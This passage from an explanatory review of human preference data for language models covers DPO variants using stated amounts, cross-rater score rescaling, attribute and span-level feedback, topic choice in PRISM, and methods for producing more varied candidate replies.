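Ordinary DPO keeps widening the implied gap between the two replies, with less and less force. The new loss is lowest when that gap equals the stated amount, so large improvements affect the model more than small ones. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training a reward model on the amounts in a similar way finds the most preferred model, provided the data cover every message and reply and the value of money to a person does not change with the amount.

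Their first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three messages, so that participants could also say which model they preferred as a whole. The method that used amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method that used amounts selected the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for DPO. This is the most direct evidence that using amounts helps, although choices alone were usually enough. The researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

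The second experiment used a reward model's scores as the ground truth. Training on the gaps between scores gave a 50% higher mean reward than training on choices, but simulated scores have none of the noise found in human scores.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real amounts, with weaker results. On held-out pairs, the amount-based method identified the preferred reply 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%, where guessing would give 50%. With pairs weighted by amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, the amount-based model won 5.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 and the DPO model 3.8%. The results also depended heavily on β: at 0.01 the amount-based method reached 65%, and at 0.25 both methods fell to 34%, well below guessing. Because the results were so unstable,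 the theorem and the first experiment support collecting sizes more strongly than any demonstrated gain in a finished model does.

### Comparing one person's scores with another's

The theorem assumes a single preference, but most datasets combine feedback from many people, and one person's 70 may not equal another's. In the aesthetic study, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. Amounts of money are also hard to compare between people, because a dollar means more to some than to others.

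The usual remedy is to rescale each person's answers. Whitfill and Slocum divided each participant's amounts by that participant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts spread. PRISM offers a version of its scores that also subtracts the person's average. Suppose one participant scores three replies 90, 80 and 70, and another scores three replies 60, 40 and 20. Subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation makes the two sets of scores identical. This is appropriate if the second participant is simply harsher and uses more of the slider, but not if they received worse replies. People see different replies in live conversations, so the developer often can't tell which is true. Rescaling also assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall.

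Counting choices has a similar problem, because it gives a mild preference for one film list as much weight as a strong preference for safe medical advice. Some rating habits also affect choices. In the aesthetic study, some experts never declared a tie, while others did so in up to a quarter of comparisons. Scores are safest to compare when one person gave them to responses to the same message. A developer can then train on the gaps between those scores, and treat comparing the size of gaps across people as a decision about whose preferences count for more.

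### Do attribute ratings add information?

In PRISM, people's general answers about which qualities matter correlated only weakly with the ratings they gave after conversations. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite reply did on each quality and how much that quality influenced their choice. These two ratings correlated strongly with each other, so asking both questions added little. Safety was the exception, because participants could rate a reply as safe without having chosen it for that reason.

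Participants also disagreed more on some of the general questions than on others. On average, they rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and their answers varied widely. A developer therefore learns more about how people differ by asking about values than by asking about factuality.

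HUMAINE's organisers chose which qualities to measure through a pilot study in which 514 people in the United States each completed six everyday tasks, using a different model for each, and rated the experience on 30 measures. Petrova and colleagues then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why many ratings rise and fall together. People barely distinguished between some of the measures. For example, ratings of how effectively a model did the task were statistically inseparable from ratings of its reasoning. The researchers reduced the 30 measures to four: task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust, ethics and safety.

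In the main study, participants declared a tie on trust in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that people may not be able to judge trust from a conversation about recipes or football. If the second explanation is right, the ties don't measure safety, and developers should set up conversations that test it, such as requests for high-stakes advice. Until someone runs such a test on the same models, the high tie rate is poor evidence that they are equally trustworthy.

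*The State of HUMAINE*, a later analysis by Prolific of data up to June 2026, finds that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in participants' five answers. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which a person's overall impression influences their answers about each quality. Some of the overlap is built in, because one of the five questions asks for the overall winner. Even so, the four attribute ratings provide much less than four separate pieces of information.

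They still provide some. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes that had an overall winner by how the attribute answers related to it:

- **Sweep**, about 42% of votes: the attributes agreed with the overall choice, with at most one tie.
- **Focus**, about 41%: some attributes favoured the winner and the rest were tied.
- **Flip**, about 17%: at least one attribute favoured the losing model.

The attribute questions add almost nothing in a sweep, and in a focus vote they narrow down the reason for the choice. In a flip they add information missing from the overall vote, for example that a participant trusted one model more but chose the other. Flips over trust were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, which suggests that many were real trade-offs rather than accidental clicks. Participants also rated how likely they were to use the winner again on a scale from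 1 to 5. The average was 4.52 after a sweep and 4.27 after a flip, but a ranking based on overall votes counts both kinds of win equally.

Participants who made two or more comparisons were also, on average, 2.7 times as likely as chance to repeat a pattern they had already produced. This may reflect a stable way of weighing qualities, or just a habit such as clicking the same column for every question.

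Developers disagree about what to do with such conflicts. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that attributes conflicted with overall preference in nearly 30% of the examples in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by an AI model. They blame the conflicts mainly on poor data. They estimate how each pair would score on every attribute and train only on the pairs where the attributes agree most. Models trained on 30% of the data, selected this way, did better than models trained on all of it.

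That is a good reason to filter noisy AI ratings. The same filter would discard many of the flips in human votes, including those where people knowingly gave up one quality for another. A developer who collects attribute ratings to learn about trade-offs should keep these votes and check a sample of the conversations for errors.

### Marks on the text and written reasons

An attribute rating may show that a reply was unclear, but not which sentence caused the problem. In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and colleagues proposed collecting feedback on parts of a reply, so that training can reward or penalise each part separately. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured what it takes to collect such marks and tried a different use for them.

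Four participants read pairs of long answers to difficult questions about documents. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. They marked about five passages in each answer, nearly all as disliked. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for a choice alone. Most of that time presumably went on reading. The extra 36 seconds would be a much larger share of the time for short replies like PRISM's, and would interrupt a live conversation.

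The researchers then gave the marks to the model that had written the answers and asked it to fix the disliked passages one at a time. Each version and its successor formed a training pair, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs. People then judged 263 comparisons among seven models. The model trained on these pairs reached an Elo rating of 1634, and the model trained on ordinary choices reached 1465, a gap that implies the first would beat the second about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The model trained on the pairs had also received extra training on the finished rewrites, so the two models differed in more than the kind of feedback.

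The participants agreed moderately on which answer was better but almost never marked the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues do not see this as a contradiction, since participants did not have to mark every fault and might accept one another's marks if asked. An unmarked passage is therefore not necessarily a good one.

A written reason can describe something that none of the replies contained. In PRISM's closing comments, one participant wrote, "Shorter blocks would be nice." Many comments were less specific, with "helpful" and "informative" among the most common adjectives. Meta's Community Alignment dataset also includes written explanations. Free text is difficult to count or compare, but it can help a developer design questions that are quicker to answer. In a pilot, CH-Wang and colleagues had three people write a short reason for every mark, then grouped the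 reasons into 39 labels that later participants could tick.

Explanations that a model writes after people have chosen need more caution. Prolific had a language model explain participants' choices, turned the explanations into features such as "commits to a recommendation", and scored the conversations again without revealing the winners. Adding these features made predictions of the choices 1.4 percentage points worse. The test did not cover participants' own reasons, which may be more reliable.

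### How often the measures agree

PRISM-X lets researchers compare four explicit measures: the opening choice, the final ranking, the slider scores and willingness to pay for a weekly subscription. Kirk and colleagues found that, within a conversation type, 65% of the measures on average had the same top model, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Slider scores and willingness to pay agreed most often, at 72.3%. The model with the highest slider score was also first in the participant's ranking 68.8% of the time, although people gave both answers in the same sitting.

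Across all participants, the disagreements largely cancelled out. Every explicit measure put the four models in the same order, with the model trained on the participant's own feedback first and the one trained on everyone's feedback second. The slider showed a small but statistically significant difference between those two, of 1.46 points out of 100. The difference in first-place rankings was not significant, and the difference in willingness to pay, 10 cents a week, fell just short of significance.

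Asking people to choose is therefore usually enough for a developer who wants to know which of several models people prefer on average, and a slider is worth adding when the models are close. Identifying one person's favourite is harder, because the ranking and the slider gave different favourites about three times in ten.

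## Which topics should the conversations cover, and who picks them?

Kirk and colleagues describe a range from factual to contested, with "What is the capital of France?" at one end and "Is abortion wrong?" at the other. Participants who know the capital will mostly prefer the reply that gives it, but two careful participants can read the same replies about abortion and choose differently, because there is no answer that everyone accepts. Most requests fall somewhere in between. For example, people broadly agree on what makes a recipe usable, but some want every step explained and others want three lines.

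If everyone asks for recipes, their choices may show who likes long replies or numbered lists, but not how they think a model should discuss religion. A developer who sees no disagreement in such data could wrongly conclude that people agree. HUMAINE's many ties on trust are ambiguous in the same way. A collector who wants to see people disagree about values therefore has to steer some conversations towards contested subjects.

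### PRISM's three instructions

Each of PRISM's three conversation types had its own instruction.

| Conversation type | What the participant could raise | Topics it made more common |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Anything | Popular culture, recipes, travel |
| Values guided | "something important to you or that represents your values" | Relationships, job searches, religion |
| Controversy guided | Something controversial, or where people in their community, culture or country would disagree | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion |

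The researchers set the type of topic, and participants chose the subject and the wording. The unguided conversations provide a baseline for the other two types. The type is only a rough guide to how contested a conversation was, because nobody checked that participants followed the instruction. At least one participant pasted part of the instruction into the chat as their message.

### Sorting 8,011 opening messages into topics

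To find out what people had talked about, Kirk and colleagues analysed the opening message of every conversation. They left out later messages because those partly respond to what a model wrote. The analysis had four steps:

1. A language model converted each message into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together.
2. A method called UMAP compressed each list to 20 numbers, which makes groups easier to find.
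3. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looked for dense groups of at least 80 messages, about 1% of the total.
4. GPT-4 Turbo named each group from its typical words and most central messages, and the researchers checked the names.

The algorithm found 22 topics and left about 30% of the messages unassigned. Job searches made up 5.6% of opening messages, religion 5.5%, recipes 4.5%, the Israel–Palestine conflict 4.0% and abortion 2.0%. The mix also reflects the date, since participants wrote in November and December 2023, when Christmas was approaching and the war in Gaza was in the news.

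Clustering of this kind can group messages by their wording rather than their purpose. For example, it grouped one participant's "Hi, I'm lonely, how are you?" with greetings. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), an analysis of 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes, tried to avoid this by having GPT-5 mini write a short description of each prompt's topic before clustering.

Kirk and colleagues then tested what predicted a participant's topic. For each of the 22 topics they fitted a linear regression:

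chance of choosing the topic = base rate + effects of gender, age, birth region, ethnicity, religion and conversation type

Each effect compares one group with a base group, such as women with men, while holding the other factors fixed. Of the 44 effects for conversation type, 37 were statistically significant at the 1% level. Conversation type affected every topic except climate change. Of the 638 effects for identity, 73 (11%) were significant. Chance alone would produce about six, so identity influences some topics. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender issues more often than men did, and people over 55 asked about elections and travel more often than those under 25. Americans raised abortion more often than participants from almost every other region.

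Even so, identity did little to predict what any one person would ask about. All the factors together, including conversation type, explained an average of 3% of the variance in topic choice, ranging from 0.8% for questions about AI to 11% for relationships. These figures somewhat understate the influence of identity, because they tend to be low when each topic is rare. The regression also cannot always separate the effects of different parts of identity. Of the participants from the Middle East, 94% were from Israel and 57% were Jewish, so their interest in the Israel–Palestine conflict could come from nationality, religion or both.

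In PRISM, one sentence of instruction changed the topics far more consistently than differences between participants did. A collector therefore cannot rely on a varied group of participants to bring up contested subjects.

### Model rankings by conversation type

The choice of topics can change which model ranks highest. In PRISM, zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones. Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Both models are long out of date, but topic choice can still affect rankings whenever models handle contested questions differently.

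Refusals may explain part of the shift. All else equal, a reply that refused to engage scored about 9 points lower on a 100-point scale. When one participant asked whether trans women should compete professionally against other women, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 gave identical replies saying they had no definitive view, and the participant scored them 5 and 6.

The mix of topics can change which model ranks first. In an invented example, model A beats model B in 60% of contested conversations and 45% of everyday ones. If two thirds of the conversations are contested, as in PRISM's design, A wins 55% overall. If only a tenth are contested, A wins 46.5%, and B ranks first. Each ranking is valid only for its own mix of topics. A developer who knows how a model will be used can calculate the result for each topic and weight it by that topic's expected share of use.

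This requires enough comparisons in every topic. In the part of the PRISM data that Kirk and colleagues used for ranking, the average pair of models has 168 comparisons. Splitting them by conversation type leaves 56 for each type, but splitting them across the 22 topics would leave about five per topic. The evidence that rankings shift therefore concerns the three broad conversation types, not individual topics.

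Topic may also help explain why PRISM and Chatbot Arena rank models differently. Among 14 models in both, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and zephyr-7b did better. Arena's visitors more often brought programming and other practical tasks. They also differed from PRISM's participants in background and in their reasons for taking part, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of topic.

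PRISM-X, by contrast, suggests that topic matters less. Kirk and colleagues found that participants preferred the two models trained on PRISM's feedback in every type of conversation, including emotional wellbeing, which none of PRISM's instructions had asked about. The advantage did not differ significantly between types. However, all the models in PRISM-X were versions of Llama, whereas PRISM's 21 models came from many developers with different policies on sensitive questions. The two results could both be right if topic matters mainly when the models being compared treat it differently.

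### Free prompts, fixed prompts and assigned tasks

PRISM used free prompts, which are opening messages that participants write themselves. Free prompts show what people care about and how they phrase it, but two people rarely write the same thing. Kirk and colleagues searched for near-identical opening messages from different people and found 273 groups, which averaged 3.8 messages each and made up about 13% of all opening messages. When they allowed only trivial differences, such as capitalization, the three largest groups were greetings, led by 60 messages that read "Hello". The largest groups on contested subjects were "Does God exist?" and "What do you think about abortion", with 14 messages each.

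Even people who asked the same question usually saw different replies, because the software chose the models at random. Two or more participants scored exactly the same reply to the same message in only 40 cases, 26 of which involved just two people. The highest and lowest scores in each case differed by 35 points on average. When one participant received identical replies from different models, the scores differed by about 6 points on average, so most of the 35-point gap comes from differences between people, not from imprecise use of the slider.

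Those differences may not reflect values. Eight participants wrote "hello", received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and gave it scores ranging from 21 to 100. Some may have wanted a warmer greeting, and others may simply score harshly. To interpret a 35-point gap on abortion, a collector has to know how much the same people's scores differ on something trivial.

With fixed prompts, the collector chooses the messages and shows them to many people, which makes a split in opinion much easier to measure. If 8 of 14 people prefer reply A, the 95% margin of error is about 26 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a large majority for either reply. If 110 of 200 prefer it, the margin is about 7 points. But the topics reflect the collector's idea of what matters. Some projects combine fixed prompts with topics that participants choose, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset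 includes prompts that many participants judged.

An assigned task is a compromise in which the collector sets the goal and the participant writes the messages. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese-language conversations in which 90 people planned recipes and trips, prepared gifts, and worked out how to learn a skill. The participants scored 6,474 replies from 1 to 5. Two people planning a trip still write different messages, but their needs are similar enough to compare.

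Because nearly everyone completed all four kinds of task, the researchers could also test whether a person's preferences carry over from one topic to another. They gave an AI judge a summary of how each person had scored replies in three kinds of task and asked it to predict that person's scores in the fourth. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for AI judges that were not given the person's history. But a much simpler method, which reused the same person's score from a similar earlier turn, reached 0.33. Much of what carried over may therefore have been how generously each person scores, rather than what they like.

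These four tasks all involve everyday planning, yet a person's scores on three of them only weakly predicted their score on the fourth. Scores on recipes are unlikely to predict any better what the same person wants from a conversation about immigration. A developer who wants to fit a model to individuals therefore needs feedback from each person on several kinds of topic.

### Comparing feedback data with ordinary use

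One way to check whether a collection covers the right subjects is to compare it with logs of ordinary use. The best known of these, WildChat, contains over a million conversations between people and free ChatGPT-based services. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) compares 500 examples from a dataset based on WildChat with 500 from each of two commissioned feedback datasets. It measures the average distance between embeddings of the requests, with a larger distance meaning that the requests are less similar. The WildChat-based dataset scored 0.865, HelpSteer2 0.848 and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data 0.751.

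HelpSteer2's high score is weak evidence about commissioned requests, because its makers commissioned the ratings but took most of the prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Anthropic's participants wrote their requests for the project, with one of two assigned aims, which may explain their dataset's lower score. The score also measures only how spread out the requests are, not which subjects they cover, so a dataset about gardening, chess and opera could score well while containing nothing about health.

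Matching topics is not enough to make a dataset resemble ordinary use. Suh and Chang's classifier could often identify a conversation's source from the human's messages alone. To test how much of this was due to topic, they compared WildChat, early Chatbot Arena conversations and ShareGPT in pairs, using subsets with the same mix of topics, aims and kinds of follow-up, and with conversations of similar length. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%.

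Suh and Chang got better results from the reverse procedure. When they selected conversations that the classifier scored as similar, most of the differences in topic and aim disappeared too. A topic list therefore captures only part of what distinguishes one group of users from another, and the rest is how they write. The experiment compared only collections of voluntary conversations, so it doesn't show how much of what makes Anthropic's paid data distinctive comes from its topics. It also covered only English and left out PRISM, which was too small.

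These differences can affect conclusions about models. Suh and Chang trained a simulated user on each of seven collections, changing only the training data, and had each simulated user bring the same 100 maths problems to the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 9.6% of conversations with the simulated user trained on WildChat, and in 26.8% with one trained on publicly shared conversations.

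### Uses that feedback data rarely cover

None of PRISM's 22 topics is about programming. This is an obvious gap, because 27% of the survey participants who had used language models said they used them for programming help.

Logs also have gaps. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) catalogued 129 sources and found that most prompts were in English and came from Western platforms such as GitHub and Reddit. The sources covered other languages, companies' private prompts and conversations with commercial assistants less well. WildChat reflects the people who chose to use it. Suh and Chang cite research showing that users in its larger release tend to be more engaged than users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. A collector should therefore not treat one log as the standard for ordinary use.

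**Languages and countries.** About 99% of the text in PRISM is in English, because its recruiters required fluency in English. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It sorted them into OpenAI's standard topic categories, and also used a program that looked for topics without a preset list. The second method found uses specific to individual countries, which standard categories can hide. OpenAI's "seeking information" category also includes questions about symptoms, celebrities and the law, although a wrong answer does far more harm on some of these topics than on others.

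**Confidential matters.** The French government runs compar:IA, a public site where people compare two models' replies in French. *compar:IA* (2026) analyzed more than 175,000 of the site's conversations and found that people asked about work, health, technology, education and culture. The paper also warns of possible bias in which questions people bring to the site. One possible cause is that people hold back private or work-related questions if a collector plans to release the conversations, and those with the most at stake in an answer may have the strongest reason to do so.

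**Emotional conversations.** *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people mostly treated ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser. When they treated it as a companion, 43.3% of the conversation was roleplay and 24.3% concerned mental health. None of PRISM's 22 topics covers roleplay, and its health topic is mostly about exercise, sleep and physical symptoms. PRISM-X filled part of this gap with a broad instruction to discuss feelings, stress or positive experiences, which produced more varied human conversations than any of the other three instructions.

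**Long tasks.** *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that two-turn exchanges make up over 60% of WildChat and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of early Chatbot Arena conversations. Conversations in its own dataset have a median of eight turns. The paper argues that people increasingly use AI for sustained work such as coding, research and planning, during which their aims change. Even an eight-turn chat is a poor substitute for a long task that an agent works through with software tools, because there the participant has to judge both the finished result and the steps that led to it.

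### The costs of inviting controversy

Asking people to be controversial produces some harmful text. OpenAI's automated moderation tool flagged 1.7% of participants' messages in PRISM and 0.2% of the models' replies, mostly for harassment. Kirk and colleagues call the overall rate exceptionally low and give it as 0.06% in their text, but their own counts put it at 0.6%. The true rate may be higher still, because the tool can miss harmful content. Kirk and colleagues released everything unfiltered, with the flags attached, so that researchers can study how models respond to such messages. A developer who trains on the data has to decide what to do with the ratings as well as the text, because someone who writes a hateful message may give the highest score to the reply that agrees with it.

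Contested subjects are also personal. One PRISM participant asked whether needing an abortion made them a bad person, and the dataset links that message to a detailed profile of the writer. An automated tool flagged 167 texts by participants for personal information, but Kirk and colleagues checked them and found none. They also let participants withdraw their data within 14 days and banned attempts to identify anyone. These steps reduce the risk, but a combination of unusual details can still identify someone. PRISM's detailed profiles make this more likely, though they also make the dataset useful for studying disagreement.

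Finally, the resulting mix differs from ordinary use because two of PRISM's three instructions direct participants toward values or controversy. A developer who wants everyday requests can restrict the data to unguided conversations, but the balanced part of the dataset has only about 2,200 of these. Developers can't easily get around these drawbacks by collecting contested conversations from simulated users, because those in PRISM-X tended to avoid subjects such as abortion.

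A model may respond to a contested question without saying anything people would disagree with. Two PRISM participants asked which religion was best, and each got almost the same reply, in which the model declined to answer and called religion a personal matter. One participant scored the reply 67 and the other 90, but the scores don't show how either would have rated a reply that took a side.

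## Can disagreement show if the replies are all alike?

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of generating candidate replies hides real disagreement. It gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person sending this message might want a reply about the comfort of faith, and another might want a secular reply about giving grief time. If all four candidate replies are secular, the religious person can only pick the kindest, and the data don't show that they wanted a religious one. The paper's remedy is Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which a model writes candidate replies that express different values.

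### A survey of 15,000 people

The argument matters only if people want different things from everyday replies. In a pilot study, about 200 people in each of five countries judged prepared replies and wrote their own. Their preferences differed most along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious values.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these dimensions by factor analysis of ten indicators, including happiness, trust, national pride and the importance of God. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists all ten. The typical answers below come from *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026).

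| One end | Other end | Survey answers typical of the first end |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional:** religion, authority, family, national pride | **Secular-rational:** reason, individual choice, social change | God is very important; abortion is never justifiable |
| **Survival:** economic and physical security, low trust in outsiders | **Self-expression:** autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions | Would not sign a petition; is careful about trusting people |

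A society can score high on one dimension and low on the other. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States is more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, yet strongly self-expressive.

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for a funny wedding toast. For each prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model wrote replies reflecting different values, and the researchers picked three: one from each end of a dimension and one balanced reply. The fourth option was Llama's default reply. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one reply to each. For 70% of the prompts, the replies differed along one of the two dimensions above. For the rest, they differed in their views of gender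 roles or of individualism.

Zhang and colleagues coded a secular-rational or self-expression reply as 1, a balanced reply as 0.5, and a traditional or survival reply as 0. They averaged each person's choices on each dimension, so someone who chose two secular replies, one balanced and one traditional would score 0.625. In every country, the scores centred on "balanced", but many people leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations of values (for example, traditional and self-expression). The five countries looked much alike. On everyday prompts, people disagreed mostly within countries, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions capture differences between societies.

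These scores leave out every choice of the default reply because it was usually secular or self-expressive, which gave people two options at that end and only one at the other. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India; random choice would give 25%. When the researchers included these choices, scores moved towards self-expression, but many people remained on the survival side, and the traditional–secular scores stayed balanced.

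Excluding default choices leaves few choices per person. If the two dimensions were equally common, each participant saw about seven prompts on each, and a typical American had about three choices left. Three random choices would place a person clearly on one side of "balanced" about 74% of the time, so some of the apparent disagreement may be chance. People also often chose the default, which shows that many were content with what the model would have said anyway.

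### The same prompts given to 21 models

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each reply with the balanced reply that participants had seen, then coded it as 1, 0.5 or 0. On the hand-picked replies, the judge matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly every model's average was both secular-rational and self-expressive.

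Only 41% of participants matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions. This figure compares people's average choices with the models' averages, and it does not mean that the other 59% disliked the models' replies. It also depends on using the survey scores that leave out the default. The stronger finding is that the models lean to one side while people centre on the middle.

The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote in English about civic engagement and inclusivity, but in Hindi about free access, neutrality and saving time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may lean differently.

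### How similar are model replies in general?

Replies can also be alike in ways unrelated to these two dimensions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto.

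Two replies to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of such replies with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of replies to the same request passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary do not explain all of the similarity. Some ideas do recur often. When the researchers asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the original evidence is inconclusive, partly because it includes no human replies for comparison.

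*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 23 models and 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity between answers to the same prompt was 0.66 for different people, 0.75 for different models, and 0.86 for repeated answers from one model. Different models were more alike than different people in every language except Basque. The human sample is small, with about three answers per prompt, but one model's answers were also more alike than people's in all 13 languages when similarity was measured by shared letter sequences instead of embeddings.

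By this measure, using several models closes about half the gap between one model and a group of people. That supports PRISM's choice to show replies from several models in the opening turn.

Preference feedback may contribute to the sameness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to favour the reply that a base model, trained only to predict text, would find more probable, even when both replies are equally correct. Even a reward model that learned this preference perfectly would push a language model towards conventional answers. If developers then collect feedback on that model's replies, participants have even fewer unusual ones to choose from. But sameness is not inevitable, as the paper also found that some models gave more varied answers than the human data they were compared with.

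### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature changes a reply's wording, but the reply can still express the same outlook. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between temperature and the range of values in the replies. Jiang and colleagues doubled the usual temperature and used min-p sampling, which filters out the least plausible words. Even then, 61% of reply pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

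The usual method also generates each candidate independently, so a rare kind of reply will probably be missing from a small set. If each reply has a probability p of expressing traditional values, the chance that at least one of four does is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four replies contained a traditional one. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional reply, each reply would have about a 4% chance of being traditional. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent replies to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, far more than a participant could reasonably compare.

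In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of reply among the candidates makes similar ones less likely. To do this, the researchers only asked the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and told it how to mark where each one began. Because the model writes all four replies in one continuous text, it can make each one different from those before it.

The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival reply rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction does not mention either dimension, so the models could already produce these replies but seldom did by default. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied replies.

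The replies differ in other ways too. Four independent GPT-4o replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of course!" and asked, in some form, what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one reply treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. A participant's choice among these shows something about how they want to be treated, although it's hard to place on either dimension.

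*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other ways to get varied candidates. In verbalized sampling, developers ask a model for several plausible replies and how likely each one is. DivPO keeps replies that are both good and rare when choosing training data.

### Training on three versions of PRISM

To see whether the missing variety affects training, Zhang and colleagues took about 6,000 opening messages from PRISM and paired them with three sets of replies:

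- replies that Llama 3.3 70B generated independently;
- PRISM's original replies, from 21 models;
- replies that Llama 3.3 70B generated together, with negatively correlated sampling.

The researchers discarded the PRISM participants' choices and replaced them with those of an AI judge based on GPT-4o. The judge simulated a person with one fixed value, for example by always choosing the most traditional reply. They repeated this for both ends of both dimensions.

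They then used these choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways. Prompt steering puts ten examples of preferred replies in the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred replies. The other two methods are DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The judge compared each adapted model with the original on 608 messages held out from training. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the target value no more than the original did.

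The table gives the win rates for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after DPO.

| Target value | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, negatively correlated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across both models and the three methods that retrain them, the win rate averaged 53% with one model's independent replies, 56% with PRISM's original replies and 75% with negatively correlated replies. Zhang and colleagues give the win rate for negatively correlated replies as around 70–90%, but seven of the 24 results were below 70%. Five of those seven were for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. Prompt steering produced smaller gains. With the smaller model and survival values, negatively correlated replies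 had a lower win rate (43%) than PRISM's original replies (49%).

The DPO formula helps explain the pattern, because its loss includes only the probabilities of replies in the stored pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training step leaves the probability of a good reply unchanged if that reply could never have been among the candidates. The theorem treats each reply separately, but in a real network, making one reply more probable also affects similar ones, which may be why PRISM's few traditional and survival replies had some effect.

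Because the experiment uses one judge for both the choices and the final test, it can show which replies best help a model learn that judge's preference even if the judge misunderstands traditional values. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, the judge agreed with the researchers 86% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 78% of the time on the survival–self-expression dimension.

However, the training used no human choices. The simulated person cares about only one value, and when the replies tied on it, the researchers picked a winner at random. A real participant given four secular replies would choose the clearest or most useful, and a model could learn from that. A win rate near 50% therefore shows that the model didn't learn the value, but it doesn't show that PRISM's feedback is useless. In PRISM-X, people preferred models trained on that feedback to the ordinary model.

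The win rates also don't measure whether the replies were still good. During training, some models began to refuse requests or print sequences of numbers, and the researchers had to strengthen the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour.

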